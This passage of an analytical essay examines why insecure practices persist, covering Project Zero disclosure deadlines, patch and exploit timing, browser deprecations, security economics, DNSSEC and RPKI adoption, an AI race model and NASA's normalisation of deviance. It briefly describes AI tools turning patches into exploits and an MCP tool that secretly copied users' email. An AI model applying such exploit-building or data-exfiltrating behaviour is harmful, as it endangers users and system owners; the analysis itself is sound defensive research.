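
Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. It may add 14 days if a patch is nearly ready, and if the vendor meets the deadline, it waits 30 days after the patch before publishing. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that Google's researchers had previously let vendors set the date for more than a decade. Under that practice, many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025, the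 team had reported 2,131 flaws under the deadline policy and had published only 95 of them without a patch.

Since February 2015, when a 14-day extension to the 90-day deadline became available, vendors have fixed 85% of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 12% during the extension. These late fixes suggest that vendors schedule their work around the deadline. One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often.

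The comparison has no control group, and Google is reporting on its own policy. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. Part of the gain may therefore come from vendors taking longer to fix flaws that other people reported. But the near disappearance of six-month delays is hard to explain without the deadline.

A vendor may fix a flaw long before the fix reaches users. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", in which the maker of a component, such as a phone's graphics chip, has a fix available but the companies that build products around the component have not yet included it. In July 2025 the team began announcing which vendor and product were affected within about a week of reporting each flaw, so that those companies would know to expect a fix.

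Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, had 57 closed reports from 2026 when the team updated it on 3 November. The median time to a fix was 42 days, though more than 40 recent reports were still open and some of those will take longer. For 46 of the 57, the team did not know when the fix first protected any user's device. Deadlines put pressure on companies to fix flaws, but six reports on the list had passed theirs without a fix, and five of those concerned Android or Pixel products from Google, which itself champions deadlines.

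### Automatic updates and refusal by browsers

In the 11 cases where Project Zero knew when users were first protected, they were protected on the same day as the fix. These cases included flaws in Microsoft's Windows, Oracle's VirtualBox and Chrome's V8, which runs programs on web pages. The makers of these products deliver updates directly to users, without waiting for a phone manufacturer to pass them on.

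Automatic updates shorten the half-life because nobody has to decide to install anything. Duebendorfer and Frei compared four browsers in Google's server logs in 2009. Chrome updated itself silently, and 97% of its active users had a new version within 21 days, compared with 24% for Opera, whose users had to download and reinstall the whole browser. The browsers had different users, which may explain some of the difference but hardly all. Servers are harder to update automatically because an unplanned change can break a business's website. A printer or security camera may have no way to update at all, and the systems that remained vulnerable to Heartbleed included many such devices.

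When operators do not fix a flaw, the makers of software they depend on can set that software to reject what is unsafe. Browser makers did this with SHA-1 certificates, setting the dates in advance. PyTorch, a library for building AI models, changed a default in 2025 to reject some unsafe model files. Changes to browsers take effect quickly because browsers update themselves.

Google and Mozilla pushed websites to adopt HTTPS, first with warnings and later with refusals. In April 2014, 45% of the million most popular sites supported it, according to Durumeric and colleagues. In January 2017, Chrome began marking unencrypted pages as "not secure" if they asked for a password or card number, and in July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page. By Google's figures, the share of pages opened in Chrome that used HTTPS rose from 30% to 45% in 2015 to between 95% and 99% around 2020.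 Free certificates from Let's Encrypt also contributed to the increase.

Growth then almost stopped, leaving a small remainder much like Heartbleed's. In October 2025 Google announced that, from October 2026, Chrome would by default ask users for permission before their first visit to any unencrypted public site. The unencrypted web would therefore still be in use, though discouraged, more than eight years after the general warning began.

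Gatekeepers such as browser makers hesitate to block insecure technology when doing so would break too much. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Engineering at Scale and User Implications*, Adam Langley of Google said that if a change affected only about 0.1% of traffic, "we just break things". When a change affected more traffic, browsers kept an insecure fallback, in some cases for 15 years. Yet Google once postponed a change that affected about 0.001% of users because it stopped some televisions from working, and gave the manufacturer a deadline to update them. People who lose a television complain loudly, even when the change gives many more people a little extra security that they may not notice. Langley added that the people affected are often the poorest, who keep old devices longest.

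Keeping an old option also allows downgrade attacks. The cryptographer Matthew Green told the same workshop about one called FREAK, which forced up-to-date browsers to accept obsolete 512-bit keys that were weak enough to crack. When researchers found the flaw, about 30% of sites with browser-trusted certificates still supported these keys. Removing a similar 512-bit option, used for agreeing on keys, would have broken 3% of the internet.

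### BEAST, RC4 and the end of TLS 1.0

Operators under pressure to act quickly can choose a bad replacement. In September 2011, the researchers Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo demonstrated BEAST, an attack on TLS 1.0, which most sites then used. TLS 1.0 encrypted text in blocks and mixed each block with the encrypted block before it. When a new message began, an eavesdropper had already seen the encrypted block that would be mixed with its first block. An attacker who could also make the victim's browser send chosen text could use this to guess a secret, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in, one character at a time.

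TLS 1.1 had fixed this weakness in 2006, but hardly any browsers or servers used that version. Almost all of them did support RC4, the cipher that Microsoft removed from Windows logins only in 2026. BEAST did not work against RC4, because RC4 did not encrypt in blocks. Operators could therefore avoid the attack by switching to RC4 in their settings, and according to Green most did.

Many sites had chosen RC4 to avoid the BEAST attack, although cryptographers had known for a decade that the cipher's output was not quite random. By early 2012 browser makers had released a small change to the way they divided messages, which stopped BEAST without a new cipher, but many sites continued to depend on RC4 long afterward. In 2013 researchers showed that an attacker who collected enough encrypted copies of the same text could use the irregularities in RC4's output to recover it. The IETF banned RC4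 from TLS in February 2015, and Chrome and Firefox dropped it in January 2016.

Choosing RC4 in 2011 was reasonable, since BEAST was a working attack and nobody had yet shown a practical one on RC4 in TLS. But operators made a mistake by leaving this emergency measure in place without setting a date to review it. BEAST's designers later presented CRIME, an attack that exploited compression in TLS. Operators responded by turning compression off without replacing it, so they did not have to trust a substitute that few people had examined.

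TLS 1.0 itself lasted much longer. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would stop supporting TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in the first half of 2020. Only about 0.5% of Chrome's encrypted connections still used either version. Mozilla disabled both in March 2020 but soon restored them because some government sites with coronavirus information depended on them. Firefox and Chrome completed the change that summer, nearly nine years after BEAST. The IETF formally deprecated both versions in March 2021, after the browsers had dropped them.

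### How soon attackers arrive

Whether a half-life of 3.5 days is fast depends on how soon attacks begin, and measurements of that time differ enormously. Google's security company Mandiant averages the time from a patch's release to the first known attack, so the figure is negative when attacks begin, on average, before the patch exists. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Mandiant's figures over time. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) starts instead from the publication of a flaw's CVE, its entry in the standard public catalogue, and uses the median. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures the time until the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists a flaw as exploited.

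| Measured by | Interval | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch to first attack, mean | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025, estimate) |
| VulnCheck | CVE to known attack, median | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Time to CISA listing, median | 8.5 days | 5 days |

All three intervals became shorter, but none of them is the definitive time to exploitation. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can pull a mean far below zero, while first attacks on old flaws lengthen VulnCheck's median. VulnCheck found that the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before publication fell from 29% to 23%. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) reports an average of under 20 hours from a project called the Zero Day Clock, with a caution that the data may not be as relevant as it looks.

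These figures describe only the flaws that someone attacked, and attackers ignore most flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), the group recorded attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The group counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

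AI tools account for some of the new discoveries. In early 2026 the security firm AISLE found 12 unknown flaws in OpenSSL, the software that contained the Heartbleed flaw, including a severe one that dated from 1998. Most flaws found by AI have not led to attacks. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) traced 1,061 published flaws to AI tools and found evidence of attacks on 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for flaws in general. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing produced more than 23,000 findings and 126 published entries, with one confirmed attack. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping research more than attacks.

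Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw within days of its publication. An AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of publication and five more groups within seven. Google's researchers thought most of the growth in attacks came from flaws that were already public. They also suggested, but had not established, that attackers might be using AI to turn patches and announcements into working attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) attributed the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures.

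The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security analyst Himanshu Anand used AI to turn a patch for React, a popular framework for building websites, into a working exploit in that time, a task that used to take experts days. When Anand reported a flaw in an online shop, he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case, a researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days while the distributors prepared patches, but other people found and published the same type of flaw within hours.

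Secrecy of this kind protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from little more than a rough idea of what it was about. This casts doubt on the argument Willis made when he introduced Project Zero's early announcements, that they would not help attackers because they contained no technical details. The product name in an announcement is much vaguer than the programmer's hint, but an attacker could still use it to decide where to point an agent.

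Anand recommends shorter deadlines, but operators are already falling behind. CyberScoop (2026) reports that Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622 flaws, three times as many as the previous record in June. According to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, which summarises a report by Verizon, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and their median time to patch was 43 days. If repair followed the curve above with a half-life of 43 days and every machine were eventually patched, 94% of machines would still be vulnerable after four days.

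Some operators now take their websites offline rather than wait for a fix. EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders' Patch Window* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that flaws in PHP, a language used to write many websites, led operators in Europe and elsewhere to do this from 21 October 2026.

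## Who pays for an insecure practice

Organisations that leave a known flaw unfixed often lose little, because much of the harm falls on other people. Economists call such harm an externality. In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that perverse incentives like this cause at least as much insecurity as technical shortcomings do.

One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, but the lower spending counts against the idea that American banks were simply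 richer or more cautious.

### When a developer gains by waiting

A company that is deciding whether to drop a weak practice gains from switching if

p · L_own > C

Here p is the chance that the switch averts a loss, L_own is the company's own part of that loss, and C is the cost of switching. Society gains from the switch under a weaker condition, because it also counts what other people would lose:

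p · (L_own + L_others) > C

Suppose a company would have to spend $2 million to replace a weak practice, and the switch has a 5% chance of averting a failure that would cost the company $10 million and everyone else $90 million. Switching would save the company only $0.5 million on average, so it rationally waits. Society as a whole, including the company, would save $5 million on average, so the decision to wait costs society a net $3 million on average. The company would switch voluntarily only if the chance of averting the failure were above 20%, although society would gain from the switch at any chance above 2%.

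In early 2000, attackers took over many people's computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson cited the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but would hardly spend $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks that the traffic came from, since they could press their customers to install defences.

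The value of p can be low even when an attack is likely, because an attacker who is blocked from using one weakness may use another. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, so there is a 1% chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, but his other figures imply 10,000 and 1%.) Fixing bugs one at a time therefore prevents few losses. A change of practice can prevent many more if it removes a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) sometimes can.

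C includes the sales a company loses by releasing its product late. Software markets tend to favour the first company to enter, because each new user makes a product more useful to the others and switching is expensive. Anderson therefore thought it perfectly rational in many markets to ship a product early and get it right by the third version. Strict security can also drive away the outside programmers whose applications make an operating system worth buying.

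### What a breach costs the company

Measurements suggest that L_own is usually modest. RAND researcher Sasha Romanosky analysed 12,000 incidents over a decade. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, a typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, about what it spent on IT security each year. That was 0.4% of annual revenue. By comparison, Romanosky told eWEEK, retailers lost 1.3% to theft and other missing stock, and online fraud took 0.9%. He added that much higher losses would have given companies a strong incentive to improve their security.

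Shareholders do not seem to penalize companies much for breaches either. *Security Breaches Don't Affect Stock Price* (Dissent, 2018) reports a study by Russell Lange and Eric Burger that compared breached companies with their peers. The breached companies' shares did 1.13% worse in the first three days after the announcement but were slightly ahead by the fourteenth day. Studies differ on the size of the effect, and some find large losses in particular sectors, such as health care.

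Losses vary a good deal around these averages, and a breach that a large company can treat as a routine expense may ruin a small supplier. In Cyentia's *IRIS 2022* (2022), small and medium-sized businesses were the victims in 89% of the incidents that cost more than 10% of annual revenue.

The low figures count against any account in which companies reform because a failure hurt them financially. They fit the cost inequality, though, since a low L_own is what makes waiting rational. They can't show that waiting harms society. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), Romanosky counted what companies paid for investigations, customer notices, credit monitoring and legal action. That leaves out customers' uncompensated losses, and if those are small too, modest spending on security is sensible for everyone. The figures also describe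 the companies that attackers broke into, which often didn't write the faulty software.

Managers may respond to more than the immediate financial loss. In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, Tosun found that the market's reaction to a company's first publicly disclosed hack was short-lived, but the hack affected the company's policies for up to five years.

### Security that buyers cannot see

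Customers could make security profitable by paying more for it, but only if they could recognise it. Anderson illustrated this problem with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Suppose that 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", are worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only lemons remain on the market, and once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000.

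When a software company spends heavily on security, its customers can see the higher price and the later release date but not the sounder code. In a passage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), Anderson and Moore concluded that developers get no reward for strengthening their code. Bucknall and colleagues note that buyers used to an insecure product may refuse to pay extra for a secure one, even if they would have paid the higher price had no alternative existed.

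Independent evaluation is the usual remedy, but its value depends on who pays the evaluator. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme, the government tested products it intended to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory and can choose the one that asks the fewest questions. Anderson worked on about half a dozen disputed Common Criteria evaluations and found none satisfactory. Disputed cases are bound to look worse than average, but he also pointed out that laboratories faced no real sanction for careless work.

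### Protocols that need other adopters

Some protections do little for the first person to install them. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, model this as a threshold. When a fraction x of users has adopted a protocol, each adopter gets a benefit B(x), which grows with x, at a cost c. People adopt without outside pressure only when B(x) > c. If B(x) is below c when x is small, nobody wants to go first, even though everyone might gain by adopting together.

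The adoption threshold depends on how a protocol's benefit grows with x, the fraction of users who have adopted it. Suppose a protocol is worth 3 units to each user at full adoption and costs 2 units to install. If the benefit rises in proportion to x, adoption has to reach about 67% before it sustains itself. Ozment and Schechter preferred a curve on which early adopters add the most, B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1 and M is the benefit at full adoption. On that curve, the same protocol (M = 3) has a threshold of about 33%.

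Protocols that prove who sent a message are also hard to adopt gradually. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned email supposedly from Alice. If he rejects all unsigned email, he misses messages from everyone who hasn't adopted signatures. If he accepts it, a forger can leave the signature off, and Bob gains almost nothing from using signatures himself. He needs a secure way to find out whether Alice signs her email.

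Subsidies, mandates and coordinated adoption by a group can push adoption over the threshold. SSH, which encrypts remote logins, hardly needed any of these, because an organisation that installed it on its own machines got nearly the full benefit at once. The payment card industry's mandate did not push HTTPS over the threshold. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 website certificates, while .com alone had 40 million names.

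DNSSEC, the signing system for the internet's directory of names, is still far from general use. It works only if the owner of a name signs its entry and someone on the user's side checks the signature. In 2025 the checking rate was 36%, and 7% of names were signed and properly linked, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). People in the industry often quote the checking rate as the adoption rate, but CircleID points out that it mostly reflects which lookup service internet providers have chosen for their customers. One provider can turn on checking for millions of people, while each name's owner has to arrange signing separately.

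DNSSEC also burdens parties that may see little benefit from it. In 2006 it could have doubled or tripled the bandwidth that a registry, the body that runs a domain such as .com, needed to answer queries, with no obvious immediate benefit to the registry. Mistakes in the setup can make a site unreachable. Several European countries' registries now automate most of the work, but .com, which holds 42% of all names, cannot do so without approval from ICANN, which oversees the naming system. Since 3 March 2026, according to the registrar Realtime Register, a mistake can also prevent a site from getting a certificate from the certificate company DigiCert, which refuses to issue one when a DNSSEC check fails. This gives the signatures a practical use, but a name whose owner never turned DNSSEC on cannot fail the check.

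RPKI, which protects the routes that traffic takes, has done better. Networks tell one another which addresses they can deliver to, and a network can mistakenly or maliciously announce someone else's addresses. RPKI lets the holder of an address block publish a signed authorisation naming the network that may announce it. Other networks can then drop announcements that contradict the authorisation. They still accept routes that have no authorisation, so a network that filters avoids Bob's problem of having to cut off those that have not joined.

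*Identifying Current Barriers in RPKI Adoption* (Testart, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) dates the RPKI standard to 2012. Authorisations first covered a majority of IPv4 routes on 1 May 2024 (Madory and Snijders, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, 2024). By February 2026, 60.3% had a valid authorisation, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). A separate daily count, APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026), lists 705,032 of 1,058,575 routes (66.6%) as valid on 20 June.

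Filtering is much rarer. In February, only 26.6% of APNIC's measurement points were behind networks that dropped invalid routes. Publishing an authorisation is easy and carries little risk, while a network that filters may cut off its own customers' legitimate traffic, partly to protect address holders elsewhere. The low figure understates the protection because some networks matter far more than others. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, since many of the largest networks reject them. The simple threshold model leaves out these differences between networks because it counts only the fraction that adopt.

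One organisation can quickly bring in many others, as happened in China. Between April and July 2026, its national registry published authorisations on behalf of the major internet providers, and the share of Chinese routes covered rose from 4% to 81%.

### What a demonstration changes

A public failure can change several terms of the cost inequality at once. It raises the developer's estimate of p, and if attackers learn the method from it, the true value rises too. The hypothetical company above would switch if a demonstration raised its estimate from 5% to 25%, because it would then expect to save $2.5 million by spending $2 million. This may have happened with MD5 in 2008, when a forged certificate authority showed that a seemingly remote attack was practical.

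A demonstration also lets buyers see a weakness that the seller could previously hide. A seller whose rivals have already fixed the fault may then lose customers. The effect is weaker if every product has the same fault, since disappointed customers have no better product to switch to. Buyers also learn little about other hidden weaknesses from a failure in one product.

Liability can also shift. If a law, contract or lawsuit made the hypothetical company responsible for more than $40 million of the $100 million loss, the company would gain from switching even at the original 5%. Fraud at British, Norwegian and Dutch cash machines simply grew until the banks could no longer be complacent.

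A demonstration does much less to change C or the need for other adopters. China Telecom was involved in several major routing accidents between 2010 and 2019. In late 2020 it joined an industry agreement on safer routing, and Kentik knows of no major accident involving a Chinese provider since. So the failures probably prompted some precautions. But almost none of China's routes had authorisations until the national registry took on the work in 2026.

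### Who bears the cost of AI failures

AI developers bear some of the costs of weak security themselves. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses a very expensive asset, so it has a strong private reason to guard them. Other failures mostly harm people who had no part in the decision:

| Weak practice | Cost of the safer choice | Who loses most if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly guarded model weights | Access rules that slow researchers down | The developer, and outsiders if thieves misuse the model |
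| Agents connected to unchecked tools | Broken compatibility and more work for tool makers | Users and the businesses that deploy the agents |
| Loosely isolated tests of agents | Slower tests and computing for monitoring | Owners of the systems that an agent reaches |

MCP, the format for connecting agents to tools, illustrates the middle row. Bucknall and colleagues found that MCP leaves much of the responsibility with application developers and users. Under its specification, users must understand and consent to all access to their data, and the organisers of its official catalogue of tools put off scanning the tools' code until a later version. In one case, an unofficial tool for the email service Postmark worked normally for 15 versions and then began secretly copying users' messages to an outside server. The users lost their privacy, while little of the direct harm fell on the protocol's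 designers.

Delay makes the problem worse because C grows with every new tool. By February 2026, 15 months after its release, MCP had about 70,000 potential servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected machines. Bucknall and colleagues suggest free scanning tools, default warnings about unverified servers, and requirements set by large companies and government agencies. They do not claim to have measured a security deficit in MCP, and they note that some weaknesses of agents have no reliable technical fix yet.

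### The race to build AI first

Competition can make developers careless even when they would suffer from a disaster themselves. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. They assumed that:

- Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
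- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1.
- The team with the highest score, its capability minus s, wins the race.
- The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e, the "enmity" between teams, runs from 0 to 1.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s·e, so the gain is d·s·e/μ. But the team also runs a greater risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by d/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(e·n), or at full safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − s.

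The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| Teams | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in most settings, and so does more knowledge, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to skimp on safety. Lower enmity (e) always makes the race safer. With two teams and μ = 1, halving enmity reduces the three risks to 0%, 56% and 42%. Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI companies, so the percentages show only how the risk changes with each assumption.

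Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. In the model, a single winner takes everything, but AI companies sell competing products side by side and sometimes cooperate. OpenAI adopted MCP four months after its rival Anthropic released the protocol. That is weak evidence of low enmity, since a shared format for tools benefits both companies without reducing any lead either has. The model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team and excludes outsiders. When a failure harms mainly outsiders, a developer has even less reason for caution than the model implies.

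The assumption that safety always sets a team back is wrong for some practices. A business whose agents read confidential files would suffer from a leak, so it may choose the more secure supplier. Suppose such customers help a team regain a fraction r of the ground it loses through safety. In the version of the model where no team knows any team's capability, the equilibrium safety level becomes s = μ/(e·n·(1 − r)). With five teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, an r of one half reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%.

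Customers can apply this pressure only to practices that they can observe and that protect them. A bank can ask how an agent handles its documents and write the answer into a contract. It has less reason to ask how the developer isolates unreleased models during tests, and little ability to check the answer. Similarly, the card companies required HTTPS only where they stood to lose money. Concern for reputation could influence more of a developer's conduct, since it does not depend on a contract, but share prices fall only briefly after most breaches, which suggests that investors, at least, do not penalize companies for long.

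## How organisations discount warnings

A company may keep a weak practice because other people suffer the consequences of failure. But organisations also ignore warnings when their own people are in danger. NASA did this twice with the space shuttle, and 14 people died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the first accident and used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety rule because nothing has yet gone wrong. The security researcher Johann Rehberger has since applied her idea to AI.

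### The Challenger launch

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to keep hot gas from escaping between the segments of its booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned in the hours before launch that cold could endanger the seals. Using data from earlier flights, they advised against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers overruled them, NASA approved the launch, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

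NASA had known of problems with the shuttle's seals since the late 1970s, according to the magazine Astronomy. Nobody could monitor the seals in flight, so engineers learned how they had performed only when a shuttle returned. On some flights, hot gas had eroded the seals more than the design allowed. The engineers looked for the cause and made a repair, such as adding heat-resistant putty, and the next shuttle returned safely.

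In Vaughan's account, NASA went through the same steps again and again:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as an eroded seal.
2. NASA formally acknowledged the possible danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. NASA formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and returned.

Reviewers compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the limit rose without anyone deciding to raise it. If reviewers accept 20% more damage each time, the limit rises more than sixfold over ten reviews.

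The managers and engineers who worked most closely on the joints had come to regard them as an acceptable risk, so nobody had to break a rule knowingly. NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and followed it. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to people inside an organisation.

Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she chose the case, because NASA seemed to have broken its rules under pressure to keep flying. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she drew on interviews and 122,000 pages of NASA material. After reading a commission member's questioning of a NASA manager, she concluded that the commission had misread NASA's decisions because it hadn't understood the agency's technical language.

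The main objection to her reading is that Thiokol's engineers did recognise the danger and managers overrode them to keep to the schedule. The trade publication SmartBrief reports that Thiokol engineers raised concerns seven years before the launch, and that the engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote a memo about the seals less than a year before it. In the last hours, NASA pressed Thiokol for data to prove that the cold was dangerous, when the safer rule would have been to delay the launch until someone showed that it was safe.

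Vaughan also counts the pressure as a cause, but disagrees about what the managers believed. She argues that years of safe returns had convinced them the risk was acceptable, and that the engineers lacked the data to change their minds. This fits the long paper trail well, since managers hiding a known danger would hardly have reviewed and formally accepted it flight after flight. It explains less about the last night, when the engineers had already concluded that the launch should wait. Managers could also have had private doubts that do not appear in the official record. Normalisation can explain why the warning did not persuade the managers, but the engineers were overruled because they had no power to stop the launch.

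NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. A piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing, and the shuttle broke apart on its return. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches without causing a disaster.

### How much a safe return proves

A safe return is some evidence that a fault is less dangerous than people feared, so it is reasonable to worry slightly less. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives an idea of how much less.

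Suppose that engineers think a foam strike destroys a shuttle either 10% of the time or 1% of the time, and consider both equally likely. Their overall estimate of the risk is 5.5% per strike. The chance of surviving seven strikes in a row is 0.9^7, or 48%, if the higher figure is correct and 0.99^7, or 93%, if the lower one is. After seven safe returns, the probability that the higher figure is correct is

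0.48 / (0.48 + 0.93) ≈ 34%

After seven escapes, the estimated risk per strike is 0.34 × 10% + 0.66 × 1%, or about 4.1%, which is only a quarter lower than it was before them.

The engineers have also learned that foam strikes are common. The risk on each flight is the chance of a strike multiplied by the chance that a strike is fatal. A near miss slightly lowers the estimated chance that a strike is fatal but may raise the estimated chance of a strike, so the estimated risk of a flight can rise after a near miss.

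### Experiments on near misses

People often draw comfort from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one, while their ratings of the manager whose mission failed differed from both. A manager who had been lucky therefore faced little criticism that might have prompted a change.

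In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses also change what people do by having participants choose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one experiment, both groups received data on failures, but only one also received a paragraph about near misses (Dillon and Tinsley supplement). That group was more inclined to take the riskier option, although it had more information about the danger.

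The participants who read about near misses felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, so they probably weren't simply revising the odds as in the calculation above. A manager who asks a team for a probability may therefore get a sensible number from people who have stopped worrying.

In later experiments on hurricanes, reported by Newswise, specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters chose less insurance if they had experienced a near miss, as did members of the public, and some people chose none. People who had previously escaped by chance were also less willing to evacuate. Participants made these choices individually and in hypothetical situations, so the experiments don't measure how large the effect is in a company where several people review a decision.

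### Learning from failure in industry

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied real organisations, comparing how their past successes and past failures affected later rocket launches. The study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. It used logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the probability of an outcome.

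Madsen and Desai found that organisations were less likely to fail if they had failed before. They estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

In 2002, foam struck a booster during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis. The mission succeeded, so NASA investigated very little. After the shuttle Columbia was lost, a commission examined 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai said in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) that failure makes a company search for solutions. He and Madsen also cautioned that organisations in other settings might learn more from success than launch organisations did.

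A more serious statistical problem is that a standard way of measuring learning from failure can make it appear in random data, as Bennett and Snyder showed in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*. The method estimates the chance of failure from two running totals, past successes and past failures. In a series of ten launches, for example, the fourth and tenth might fail purely by chance. The first four launches have no past failures, and the one that fails has the most past successes, three. The next six each have one past failure, and again the one that fails has the most past successes, eight. Among launches with the same number of past failures, more successes therefore always seem to make failure more likely. Since the true risk is constant, the calculation offsets this false effect by making past failures appear to reduce the risk.

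Bennett and Snyder tested the method on records of American liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure. They found strong evidence of learning, but when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent effect was twice as large. They then used a method without this fault, which examined whether a death changed the result of the next operation at the same hospital, and found little evidence of learning. After a death, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, compared with an average risk of just over 1%.

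The transplant study did not rerun the launch study, whose extra controls may have reduced the problem. Its test looked only at the next few operations, so it would miss the effect of a redesign that took a year. Patients can also die when the surgeons have made no mistake. The 89% and 34% figures are doubtful, but the transplant results don't prove that rocket makers learn nothing from a crash. The contrast between the Atlantis and Columbia investigations does not depend on this method, though a large investigation doesn't guarantee a safer organisation.

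### When people treat a near miss as a warning

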